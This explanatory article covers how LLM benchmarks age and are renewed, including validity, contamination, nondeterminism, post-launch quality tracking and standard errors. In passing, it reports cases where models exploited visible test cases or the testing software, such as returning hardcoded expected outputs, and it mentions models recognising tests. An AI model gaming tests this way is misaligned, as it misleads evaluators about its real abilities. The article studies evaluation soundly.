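# Renewing Output-Based Benchmarks for Successive Generations of Large Language Models

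## What is an output-based benchmark, and what does renewing one involve?

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict how a passage continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers on different runs. For example, if a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.06 after "The capital of Australia is", about 6 in 100 runs will name Sydney.

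A benchmark is a set of tasks together with the rules for running a model on them and scoring its outputs. It is output-based when the score depends only on those outputs. People mostly evaluate models by scoring their outputs because nobody can yet tell from the billions of numbers inside a model whether it will write sound code or give good medical advice.

Benchmarks go out of date quickly. The company Artificial Analysis runs new models on several benchmarks and averages the results into an index. In November 2026 the index used nine benchmarks, none of which had been in it in the same form in January.

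### Items, harness, scoring rule, conclusion

An invented test of travel planning might contain this item: "A train leaves at 14:50 and takes 2 hours 25 minutes. The walk from the station to a meeting takes 20 minutes. The meeting starts at 17:30. How early or late does the traveller arrive?" The item also includes its reference answer, "5 minutes late."

Testing a model on the item requires a harness, which is the software, tools, prompts and limits with which the model runs. One harness might send only the question and cut the reply off after 50 tokens, while another might tell the model to work step by step and let it run code. The same model could easily fail under the first and pass under the second. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, a multiple-choice exam for models, found that step-by-step reasoning raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o by 19% compared with answering directly.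 Tests of longer work use more elaborate harnesses. In AA-Briefcase, a test built around multi-week business projects, Artificial Analysis gives the model a computer without internet access, a folder of source files and up to 500 turns per task.

The scoring rule turns the output into a number. Suppose the model ends its reply to the train question with "Answer: five minutes late". A rule that requires the exact characters "5 minutes late" gives it zero. A judge model, a second language model that does the grading, would probably accept the answer. Multiple-choice exams can also be scored in different ways. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) took GPT-3's choice to be whichever of the tokens A, B, C and D it gave the highest probability, so the model did not have to write out an answer. Artificial Analysis lets models write freely,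 then has a program search the text for "Answer:" and a letter, with eight fallback patterns if that fails. On MMLU-Pro, Wang and colleagues used two patterns and, if both failed, picked an option at random, so a reply that the program could not read still had about one chance in ten of being marked correct.

Scoring rules can also be wrong. Until September 2026, Artificial Analysis allowed programs 60 seconds to run in SciCode, a test of scientific programming, so correct but slow programs failed. The company raised the limit to 300 seconds and regraded.

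Someone then draws a conclusion from the score. If the model gets 82% on 500 items like the train question, it follows fairly directly that it solves about four in five timetable puzzles of this sort under this harness. The score is weaker evidence for what people will want to say, that the model can plan journeys or would make a good travel assistant, because a travel assistant also has to find the timetable and ask whether the traveller has a heavy suitcase, and no item tested either. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) made a similar objection to *GLUE*, a 2018 collection of English-language tasks. It argued that by presenting a particular set of tasks as a "general-purpose" evaluation, GLUE's designers suggested that success on them was progress towards a full solution to language understanding.

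### Construct, validity and reliability

The terms for this problem come from educational and psychological testing. A benchmark's construct is the ability or tendency its designers want to measure, such as software engineering skill. Validity is how well the evidence supports a conclusion drawn from a score. Reliability is how consistent the score is across repeated measurements.

A test can be reliable but invalid. A restaurant might pick its cooks with a written quiz on the names of kitchen knives. If an applicant takes the quiz on Monday and again on Friday and gets the same mark, the quiz is reliable, but it is still almost useless for judging who can cook.

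Ehud Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of Aberdeen, lists validity among the unsolved problems in evaluating language models. In *NLG Evaluation*, Reiter (2026) writes that many benchmarks do not measure what their makers claim. One study he cites tested models on health queries. The models did well when researchers gave them the scenario directly or had another language model play the patient, but much worse with real people, who often explain themselves in a confused way. A hospital that chose a system for patients using a benchmark of tidy written scenarios would be making a mistake, even if the benchmark gave the same score every time. In another of Reiter's examples, models got very high scores without seeing the input data, by picking up on subtle clues in the wording of the questions.

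Reliability is often easier to improve than validity. Wang and colleagues tested models with 24 differently worded prompts and found that scores varied by 4 to 5% on the older exam MMLU, but only by about 2% on MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro is therefore more reliable in this respect, but the result doesn't show whether either exam measures what a given user cares about.

Validity is a property of the conclusion drawn from a benchmark's scores, so it can change even when the items don't. A benchmark that once separated strong models from weak ones may provide very little information about models released two years later. This has happened repeatedly with general-purpose benchmarks.

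### From GLUE to Humanity's Last Exam

In April 2018 most language systems could do only the one task they were designed for. In response, *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine existing tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, into a single averaged score. By early July 2019 the best system scored 88.4, against 87.1 for human non-experts. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) therefore kept the two hardest GLUE tasks and added six others, chosen because they were difficult for systems at the time.

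About a year after SuperGLUE's release, models again roughly matched human performance. Hendrycks and colleagues took this to suggest that such tests were missing important parts of language understanding, including most of the specialised knowledge that models pick up from books and websites. In September 2020 they released the exam now known as MMLU, which has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They thought MMLU was likely to be "an enduring and informative goalpost", and by the standards of the field it was. OpenAI's GPT-4 reached 86.4% in March 2023.

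GPQA followed in November 2023. Experts wrote its 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry so that skilled non-experts could not find the answers by searching the web. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the original scores: 65% for experts in the relevant field, 34% for skilled non-experts who spent over half an hour per question with web access, and 39% for GPT-4.

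Wang and colleagues released MMLU-Pro in June 2024 to fix problems with MMLU, on which the leading models scored 86 to 87%. They attributed these similar scores to easy knowledge questions, faulty items and the small number of answer options, which they raised from four to ten. The new test separated the models again. GPT-4o scored 72.6% on MMLU-Pro, 9 points ahead of GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier OpenAI model that it had led by only 1 point on MMLU.

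Finally, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) appeared in January 2025, when models were scoring above 90% on MMLU. It had 3,000 questions at the edge of expert knowledge and was meant to be "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". According to the research group Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 specialists contributed questions and competed for a prize pool of $500,000. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, which appeared in *Nature*, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe a version reduced to 2,500 questions.

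Most benchmarks in this succession no longer help to compare the best models in late 2026. GLUE, SuperGLUE and MMLU stopped doing so years ago, and Artificial Analysis took MMLU-Pro out of its index in January 2026. In May 2026, *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* still described GPQA Diamond, the 198 best questions of GPQA, as "a meaningful discriminator" between top systems, but Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it as saturated in September. The top score on the original Humanity's Last Exam was 55.5% in August, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, which left some room for improvement. But in October Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced it with HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions, which is now the only test in the succession that counts towards the index.

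An old test can stay in use for a narrower purpose. Artificial Analysis still bases its separate index of multilingual ability on a translated and shortened version of MMLU, with about 400 questions per language.

### How tests age, and the forms of renewal

A benchmark can become less useful in four ways even if nobody changes it. The best models can all come to score near the ceiling (saturation). Its questions or answers can leak into models' training data (contamination). Its faults, such as wrong answers in the key, can matter much more once models get nearly everything else right than they did when models failed most items. Models can also recognise it as a test (evaluation awareness), so their behaviour may no longer show what they would do in ordinary use.

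"Renewal" can mean several different things, the most modest of which is correcting a benchmark's existing items. In 2026 Artificial Analysis corrected 16 answer keys in its 100-question test of reasoning over long documents. Terminal-Bench, in which a model carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal, kept all 89 tasks for version 2.1 but repaired the instructions and the computing environments. Such corrections fix faults but don't help if the questions have leaked, because a corrected question is as public as it was before.

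Making the test harder means adding difficult items, removing easy ones, or both. For MMLU-Pro, Wang and colleagues ran eight small models on MMLU, removed the 5,886 questions that more than four of them answered correctly, and added harder problems from other collections. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis began scoring models on only 40 of the 70 research-level physics problems in a test called CritPt v2, after removing the 30 that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts. Removing easy problems can lower a model's score even when its ability hasn't changed. A model that solves all 30 of the removed problems and half of the other 40 scores 71% on the full set and 50% on the harder one.

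Selecting items by what models get wrong can also make comparisons between models unfair. Humanity's Last Exam chose questions partly by testing them on six models of the time, including GPT-4o. The exam may therefore be biased against those six, and Artificial Analysis advises against comparing them directly with models that were not used in the selection.

Some tests get new questions on a schedule. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school students, has new problems every year, and in August 2025 Artificial Analysis replaced the 2024 paper with the 2025 one. A new paper deals with leaked questions, at least for a while, but it is harder than the old one only by accident, because its setters write for students. Five months after the switch, Artificial Analysis dropped the contest from its index.

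Replacement means retiring a test and introducing another, as when SuperGLUE replaced GLUE. It gives designers the most freedom and lets them keep the new questions secret. Since October 2026, 60% of the Artificial Analysis index has come from tests with private questions or held-out answers. However, scores from the old and new tests don't form a continuous record. For example, scores on HLE-Diamond are not directly comparable with those on Artificial Analysis's earlier version of Humanity's Last Exam, even though the questions share an origin. This is partly because 272 of HLE-Diamond's questions include images, while the earlier version used only text.

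Designers can also change what they measure. FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test from the company Cognition, grades whether the maintainers of a real software project would accept the model's change, as well as whether the program runs correctly. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models scored 96 to 98% on single attempts, but averaged 85.8% when credit required consistent success across repeated runs and close variants of a task. Kelly and colleagues use "reliability" for this consistency in the model, which is separate from the reliability of the test that measures it.

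## What can outputs show about a model whose workings are hidden?

Suppose three models all answer "5 minutes late" to the train question above. The first was trained on the question and recalls the answer. The second has learned that travellers in such puzzles tend to arrive slightly late, and guesses. The third adds up the times. All three get full marks, but only the third would be useful to someone planning a real train journey.

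A tester can't tell these models apart from one answer, but might from several. If the tester moves the departure to 14:35, the correct answer becomes "10 minutes early", and the first two models will probably still answer "5 minutes late". In a lot of validation, the tester similarly thinks of different ways a model could have earned its score, then looks for items on which those ways would produce different outputs.

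The method is limited because testers can only rule out explanations they think of. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, give an example that is easy to overlook. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination bans calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on the exam therefore wouldn't predict its performance with larger numbers, which are hard for language models.

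### Unreadable weights and withheld facts

Someone can examine all of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and still not know whether the model recalled an answer or worked it out, and only better science will help them tell.

Developers also withhold facts that they know or could easily find out. They rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't search it for test questions. Some show users only a summary of the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Most leading models run on the developer's computers and users reach them over the internet, so the developer can change a model, or the software around it, without telling anyone. Developers could solve these problems by disclosing these facts, without any scientific advance.

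Downloadable weights let users keep a fixed copy of a model. A hospital that does this knows that the model it tested in March is the one it is running in June, but it usually still doesn't know what was in the training data.

### The argument from a score to a claim

Psychologists face a similar problem because they cannot observe a person's anxiety or intelligence directly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) set out the approach that benchmark researchers now borrow.

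They imagine a test, X, on which students' scores have a correlation of 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.) X can be used to predict sweaty palms without any interpretation of what it measures. But if someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, they need to consider other explanations. Perhaps X measures academic ambition, and ambitious students sweat at bad news. Further studies can help to decide. In the example, X also has a correlation of 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the students are, which fits anxiety. It has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

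Cronbach and Meehl called the system of relationships that a theory predicts around a construct its "nomological network". Nobody can validate a test of the construct without such a network, because no result would count for or against the test. A surprising result can be hard to interpret even with a network. If two tests of anxiety disagree, the fault could lie in either test or in the concept of anxiety behind them.

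Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." On this view, validation is an argument from a score to a claim.

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, quote that line and build a framework for AI on it. They first ask whether a claim is about a criterion, which can be measured directly, or a construct, which can't. Suppose a model solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The claim that it can also do the exercises in a linear algebra textbook is about a criterion, and anyone can check it by giving the model some of them. The claim that it has reached expert-level mathematical reasoning is about a construct and needs much more support. The problems would have to cover what matters in mathematical reasoning, and the scores would have to agree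 with other measures of it and differ from measures of unrelated things, such as memorisation.

Outputs can sometimes support a claim about a criterion even when a model's workings are hidden. If Olympiad scores reliably predict textbook scores, a university choosing a tutoring system can use the Olympiad scores without knowing how the models solve either kind of problem. But the university is assuming that the relationship holds for models built after researchers established it.

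### How well benchmarks support their claims

Bean and colleagues examined how often benchmark designers make this kind of argument. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and screening by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, cut them further to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and recorded how each defined its construct, chose its tasks and scored the results.

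About 78% of the articles defined what their benchmarks were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, so only about two in five benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. About 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, so readers of the rest could not tell whether a two-point lead reflected a better model or chance.

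These figures describe what the articles reported, and a benchmark may be valid even if its designers never argued that it was. The review also involved a fair amount of judgement, and agreement between two reviewers reading the same article averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample came from conferences, so it left out tests that companies release without peer review. Still, the gaps are large enough that a reader shouldn't assume somebody has validated a benchmark just because it is well known. The same is true in psychology, where Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice and that the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

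In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether benchmarks relate to each other as their labels suggest. If the labels are accurate, two reasoning tests should rank models similarly, while a reasoning test and a knowledge test should agree less. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, excluded eight that were saturated or too sensitive to answer format, and compared how the other 48 ranked the models.

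Reasoning tests often agreed with knowledge tests as well as tests within each group agreed with one another. Tests of the same safety property, such as bias, often agreed only weakly. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing an answer format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as measuring the same construct did.

The bias test BBQ includes items such as "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The correct choice is "Not answerable". A model with a stereotype about men might choose John, but so might a model that is bad at working out what a passage implies. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ tracked scores on reasoning tests more closely than scores on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new commercial model, and a company could raise it by improving the model's reasoning without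 making the model less biased.

The results for reasoning and knowledge are harder to interpret. In a school with pupils of all ages, height and vocabulary would be strongly correlated because both increase with age, even though they are different things. Larger and newer models may likewise be better at both reasoning and recall. Desai and colleagues show that a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark is weak evidence of anything specific to reasoning. They don't show that reasoning and recall are one ability, because they didn't remove the effect of general ability.

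### Why failure shows less than success

A model that proves a difficult theorem that was not in its training data has shown that it can prove it, but a model that fails may still be able to. Perhaps the tester's instructions were confusing, the software running the test cut the model off, or the program that graded the proof couldn't read it. Testers use the term "elicitation" for the effort to get a model's best performance, and a low score can always mean that they didn't do enough of it.

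Formatting is a common cause of failure. About 21% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed required structured output, such as the data format JSON. A model can fail these for leaving out a bracket, even if its answer is otherwise correct.

Desai and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared their rankings with those from HELM, an earlier study of many benchmarks. On ten shared benchmarks the rankings agreed well, with an average correlation of 0.74. On four that required freely written answers to match a reference exactly, the average was only 0.25, probably because HELM's prompts included worked examples for models to copy and the newer study's didn't. The studies shared only three models, so these figures are rough, but the difference is large.

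How long a model may reason before it answers also affects its outputs. LiveNerf, a small open-source project, tracks Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a fixed set of 78 questions. NinjaHawk (2026) reports in *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* that reducing the model's reasoning effort from high to low, with the same weights and questions, cut its output by 62% and its accuracy by 8.3 percentage points. The drop in accuracy has an uncertainty of ±4.5 points, so the true effect could be a good deal smaller or larger. The drop would also be smaller on an ordinary benchmark, because NinjaHawk chose questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time, which ruled out about 97% of the 2,336 candidates.

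Repeated attempts can help show whether a model can't do a task or just does it unreliably. Bean and colleagues describe a study in which the highest scores came from outputs that the models were unlikely to produce, so the models could do the tasks but usually didn't. That should count as a failure for a user who needs one dependable answer, but not for someone assessing whether a model could help with a cyberattack, because an attacker can try a hundred times.

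A model can also pass a test without having the ability being tested. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites cases from the evaluation group METR in which leading models exploited visible test cases or the testing software instead of doing the task. For example, a model that can see that a program must return 12 for one input and 20 for another could write a program that just returns those numbers. A tester can often catch this by reading the program or trying a third input. When a model fails, it is much harder to rule out every way the test might have kept it from succeeding, so showing that a model cannot do something usually takes more evidence than showing that it did.

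### Carrying a validation over to new models

A validation study can only include models that exist at the time. Suppose a study of 2024 models finds that a model's score on a mathematics exam predicts how well it does a company's accounts. Developers then train the next generation on thousands of exam-style problems. The new models score higher on the exam but are no better at accounts, so the company would overestimate them if it relied on the 2024 study.

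Cronbach and Meehl discuss coaching, the human version of this problem. A test is still a valid measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves pupils' schoolwork along with their scores, but a poor one if coaching improves only their test-taking. Bean and colleagues argue that popular benchmarks face a similar problem even when no test item leaks, because developers keep the techniques that raise scores on them.

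Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, identify the same weakness in judge models that grade search engines. To show that a judge model can recognise the best search systems, researchers usually test it on systems that existed when they assembled the test data. But the judge needs to recognise the best future systems, which may work very differently. Keeping the procedure constant doesn't solve this. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on deliberate attacks against AI systems, argues that using the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement.

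The problem may not always be severe. Desai and colleagues repeated their analysis separately on 27 models released before October 2024 and 26 released after it, and their findings held in both groups. So the relationships between benchmarks don't necessarily change with every generation. But the analysis compared benchmarks with each other, and two benchmarks could keep agreeing while both became worse at predicting how well models do useful work. Checking for this requires comparing benchmark scores with performance on that work again whenever the models change much.

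### Could interpretability supply the missing evidence?

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a model do. If they succeeded, testers wouldn't have to infer a model's method from its answers. Cronbach and Meehl similarly recommended watching people take a test. One researcher who did so found that a US Navy aptitude test drew on two different abilities, spatial visualisation and mathematical reasoning.

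So far, interpretability provides only part of this. One idea is that safety training changes a model's outputs without fully changing its internal representations. If so, a model could pass an output test while keeping much of what the training was meant to remove, and only examining its internals would reveal this. Ulurmak and Kurban conclude that such accounts are still hypotheses about particular models and interventions, and they want researchers to validate any internal indicator before treating it as a measure of safety.

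That validation would face the same difficulties as validating a benchmark. An internal signal that marks recall in one model might mean something else in the next, and researchers would have to check it against behaviour, for instance by altering the signal and seeing whether the answers change. They would also need access to the weights, which outsiders don't have for most leading models. For now, interpretability can strengthen a specific argument about one model, but it can't replace output-based tests.

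### Checking hosted models after launch

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had got worse. The complaints were justified, even though nobody had changed the models' weights. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, the software developer Simon Willison noted that such complaints are often unfounded, and that Anthropic had said it doesn't change a released model's weights without changing the version number.

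Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes a decline in the quality of Claude's responses to three bugs in the systems that run the models. One sent some requests to servers configured for much longer texts. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and the third sometimes dropped the most probable next token. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The company admitted it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

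Something similar happened in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the complaints to three unrelated product changes. One was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour, but it kept clearing it at every turn, which made Claude seem forgetful (Willison, 2026, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*). Another was an instruction to be less wordy. Combined with other prompt changes, it made Claude's code worse, and Anthropic withdrew it after four days. Once again, the company's evaluations didn't reproduce the problems at first.

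Independent trackers such as LiveNerf test for changes like these from outside. LiveNerf runs its 78 questions on Opus 5.5 every day through a fixed version of Claude Code. Accuracy was 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the ten after that. NinjaHawk found no statistically significant decline.

This is fairly good evidence against a large, lasting drop on questions of this kind, but the smallest change that LiveNerf can reliably detect over ten days is about 6.6 points. In a trial, replacing Opus 5.5 with the older Opus 5 lowered the score by 3.8 points, with an uncertainty of ±6.3, so if NinjaHawk had secretly made that swap, it would have been hard to spot from accuracy alone. An audit of 80 questions also found eight answer keys that looked wrong and about 30 ambiguous questions. Choosing questions that a model answers inconsistently makes a tracker more sensitive,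 but it also tends to select questions that nobody could grade consistently.

LiveNerf would probably have missed the bugs of 2025. At first, the routing fault affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Even if all those answers had been wrong, a score of 58.4% would have fallen by only half a point. In the worst hour, the fault affected 16% of requests, which could have lowered the score by about nine points, but a ten-day average would have hidden most of that drop. And because LiveNerf uses a fixed version of Claude Code, it wouldn't detect a fault introduced by an update to it.

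Answer length may be a more sensitive signal. The older model produced about 23% fewer tokens than Opus 5.5, and low reasoning effort had an even larger effect. A sudden change in length would be a good reason to investigate, although it wouldn't show that the answers had got worse.

Trackers that follow several models can also check whether the test itself has changed. Fronset's *Before Blaming the Model, Check Whether the Whole Task Moved* describes small shifts in its scores after 16 October 2026. On one task, several models' scores fell by exactly 0.07. Fronset interprets this as a change in something about the task, since separate changes to the models would be unlikely to produce the same drop. An update to a hosted judge model could cause a shift like this by changing how it grades every model's answers.

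## How much of a benchmark score is chance?

LiveNerf's ten-day averages for Opus 5.5 differed by about two points, with no sign that the model had changed. Scores like these can vary because models sample tokens at random and the computers running them round calculations slightly differently from one moment to the next. Other reasonable choices of prompt wording and test items would also have produced a different score.

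Running a test again shows how much the random draws affect the score, but not how much the wording or the items do, because those are the same in every run.

### Random draws of tokens

Most papers that test models on long programming tasks report the score from a single run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) examines how much such scores depend on chance, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which a model has to fix a reported problem in real software. The study tested three models with two harnesses and two settings for sampling randomness, and ran each combination ten times.

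The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. With one harness, the model Qwen3-32B scored from 21.4% to 26.4%. A developer who happened to get the lowest score before a change and the highest afterwards would have seen a five-point improvement, even if the change did nothing. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the typical level of variation, a developer needs about 9 runs of each system to reliably detect a 2-point improvement and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement.

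### Why temperature zero does not remove the randomness

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same question should always get the same answer, but in practice it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explains why.

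The cause starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds it to 1,000. Adding another 4 leaves it at 1,000. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

A model does an enormous number of additions for each token, and their order, which affects the rounding, depends on how busy the server is. The server processes several users' requests together in a batch. When the batch is large, each part of the chip can do a whole sum by itself. When the batch is small, the software may split one sum between several parts to keep them all busy, then combine the results. Users can't see or control how many other people are sending requests, so the rounding is random from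 their point of view.

These tiny differences usually don't matter because one token is clearly the most probable, but sometimes two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, "have" was slightly ahead, with 46.65% to 46.64% for "know". Once the two runs have picked different words, each continues from its own text, and the final outputs can be very different.

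Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. Starting at the 103rd token, 992 answers gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

Thinking Machines Lab then rewrote the programs that do the additions so that they always used the same order, whatever the size of the batch. All 1,000 answers came out identical, which is strong evidence that batch size had caused the differences. The company also found that a chip repeating the same multiplication on the same data gave the same result every time. This is evidence against the explanation many people had given, that the parts of a chip finish their work in an unpredictable order.

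With the fix, a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 answers in a speed test. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), such programs still give different results on chips of different designs. Somebody who tests a model over the internet also can't install them on the developer's servers.

Rounding can have a large effect on the score of a short test. Yuan and colleagues ran small models at temperature zero on 12 hardware set-ups, with different chips, numbers of chips and batch sizes. For one small reasoning model, the standard deviation of the score (its typical distance from the average) was about 9 points on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, but only 1 point on a test of 500 mathematics problems, where lucky and unlucky answers had more chance to cancel out. When the computers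 calculated with 32 bits per number instead of 16, the variation almost disappeared on both tests.

Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores varied at least as much at temperature zero as at the models' usual settings. Two runs by Qwen3-32B were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the model looked in one file, put its correction in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched the whole folder and solved the task.

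Setting the temperature to zero can also change what the test measures. With one harness, the average score of the model DeepSWE-preview fell from 31.4% at its usual temperature to 20.4% at zero. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores. Suppose that at its normal temperature a model gets one true-or-false question right 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. At zero, it will always get the first right and the second wrong. Its answers become more consistent, but the test no longer measures how the model performs as people use it.

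### The wording of the prompt

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered questions from existing benchmarks without changing the correct answers. The alterations included typos, stray spaces, extra punctuation and paraphrases written by a model. A single alteration changed the relative ranking of models in 63% of cases.

On six multiple-choice exams, the most harmful alteration to individual words, such as typos, lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 by an average of 6.5% and that of GPT-5 by 9.3%. The most harmful paraphrases lowered accuracy by 0.4% and 5.7%, respectively. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and its accuracy might have fallen less with more. They also ran each version of a question only once, so some of the apparent sensitivity to wording is the randomness described above.

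Well-meant additions to a prompt can lower a benchmark score more than typos do. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) tested a small Qwen model on 30 cases that required it to answer from supplied documents and cite them. The model passed 26 cases with the original prompt, but only 9 after Commey added a set of general-purpose rules.

Adding more items to a benchmark gives a more precise score for one prompt, but doesn't reduce the difference between prompts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows that error estimates that ignore wording or the choice of judge model therefore become more misleading as the amount of data grows. A tester can deal with this by averaging results over several reasonable wordings.

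### The choice of items and the standard error

The score would still depend on chance even if the model always gave the same answers and the wording made no difference. The travel-planning test could have used 500 other timetable puzzles that were just as good, and the model would probably have scored slightly higher or lower on those.

Statisticians treat the items as a random sample from a very large pool of possible items. Suppose the model would get a proportion p of the whole pool right. One item, scored 0 or 1, then has a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent items divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard error, which is roughly how far the score will typically be from p:

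standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Nobody knows p, so testers use the observed score in its place. For a model that gets 80% on 500 items, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 76.5% to 83.5%. If the model answered each item once, this interval also accounts for the randomness in how it samples tokens. Because n is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

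Suppose another model scores about 80% on a different set of 500 items. The variances add, so the standard error of the difference is √(1.8² + 1.8²), or 2.5 points. The scores must differ by about 5 points for the difference to be significant at the 95% level. On many leaderboards the top models are closer than that, which is one sign of saturation.

### Comparing models item by item

Two models usually take the same test, which allows a better comparison. Hard items tend to be hard for both, so a test that happens to contain too many of them lowers both scores, and much of this chance error cancels out in the difference between them.

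Suppose 6% of the 500 items are solved only by model A and 4% only by model B. A is ahead by 30 items to 20, or 2 points, and the models have the same result on the other 450. We can find the standard error by scoring each item +1 if only A solves it, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. These scores average 0.02, with a variance of 0.06 + 0.04 − 0.02², or 0.0996. The standard error is √(0.0996/500), or 1.4 points, compared with 2.5 for models that took separate tests. But the 95% interval still runs from −0.8 to 4.8 points, so B might be as good as A or slightly better.

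The advice to report standard errors for language models and to compare models item by item comes from Miller, though the statistics behind it are old. He also gives a formula for how many items a test needs. If A really is 2 points better and the models disagree on 10% of items, as they do here, a test needs about 1,950 items to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, applied this approach to more than 100,000 pairs of models. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, two typical models that score about 50% need an 11-point gap for the difference to be significant when only their overall scores are compared. Comparing item by item reduces this to 8 points. If the tester also averages many answers to each problem, 2 to 4 points can be enough.

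Readers often can't compare models item by item, because developers publish only overall scores. They can instead use Wang's finding that, on many tests, the standard error of the paired difference between two models is about the same as that of one model's score. At 80% on 500 items, that is 1.8 points, so a gap of less than about 3.5 points is not convincing evidence that one model is better.

### Related items and small tests

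The formula for the standard error assumes that the items are independent, but many tests contain groups of related ones. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get most of the questions about it wrong. If a model got either all or none of the questions right for each passage, DROP would provide only 588 independent pieces of evidence.

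Miller's solution is a clustered standard error, which adds a term for each pair of questions about the same passage. The term is positive when the model did better than average on both questions or worse than average on both. For one Anthropic model on DROP, this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62.

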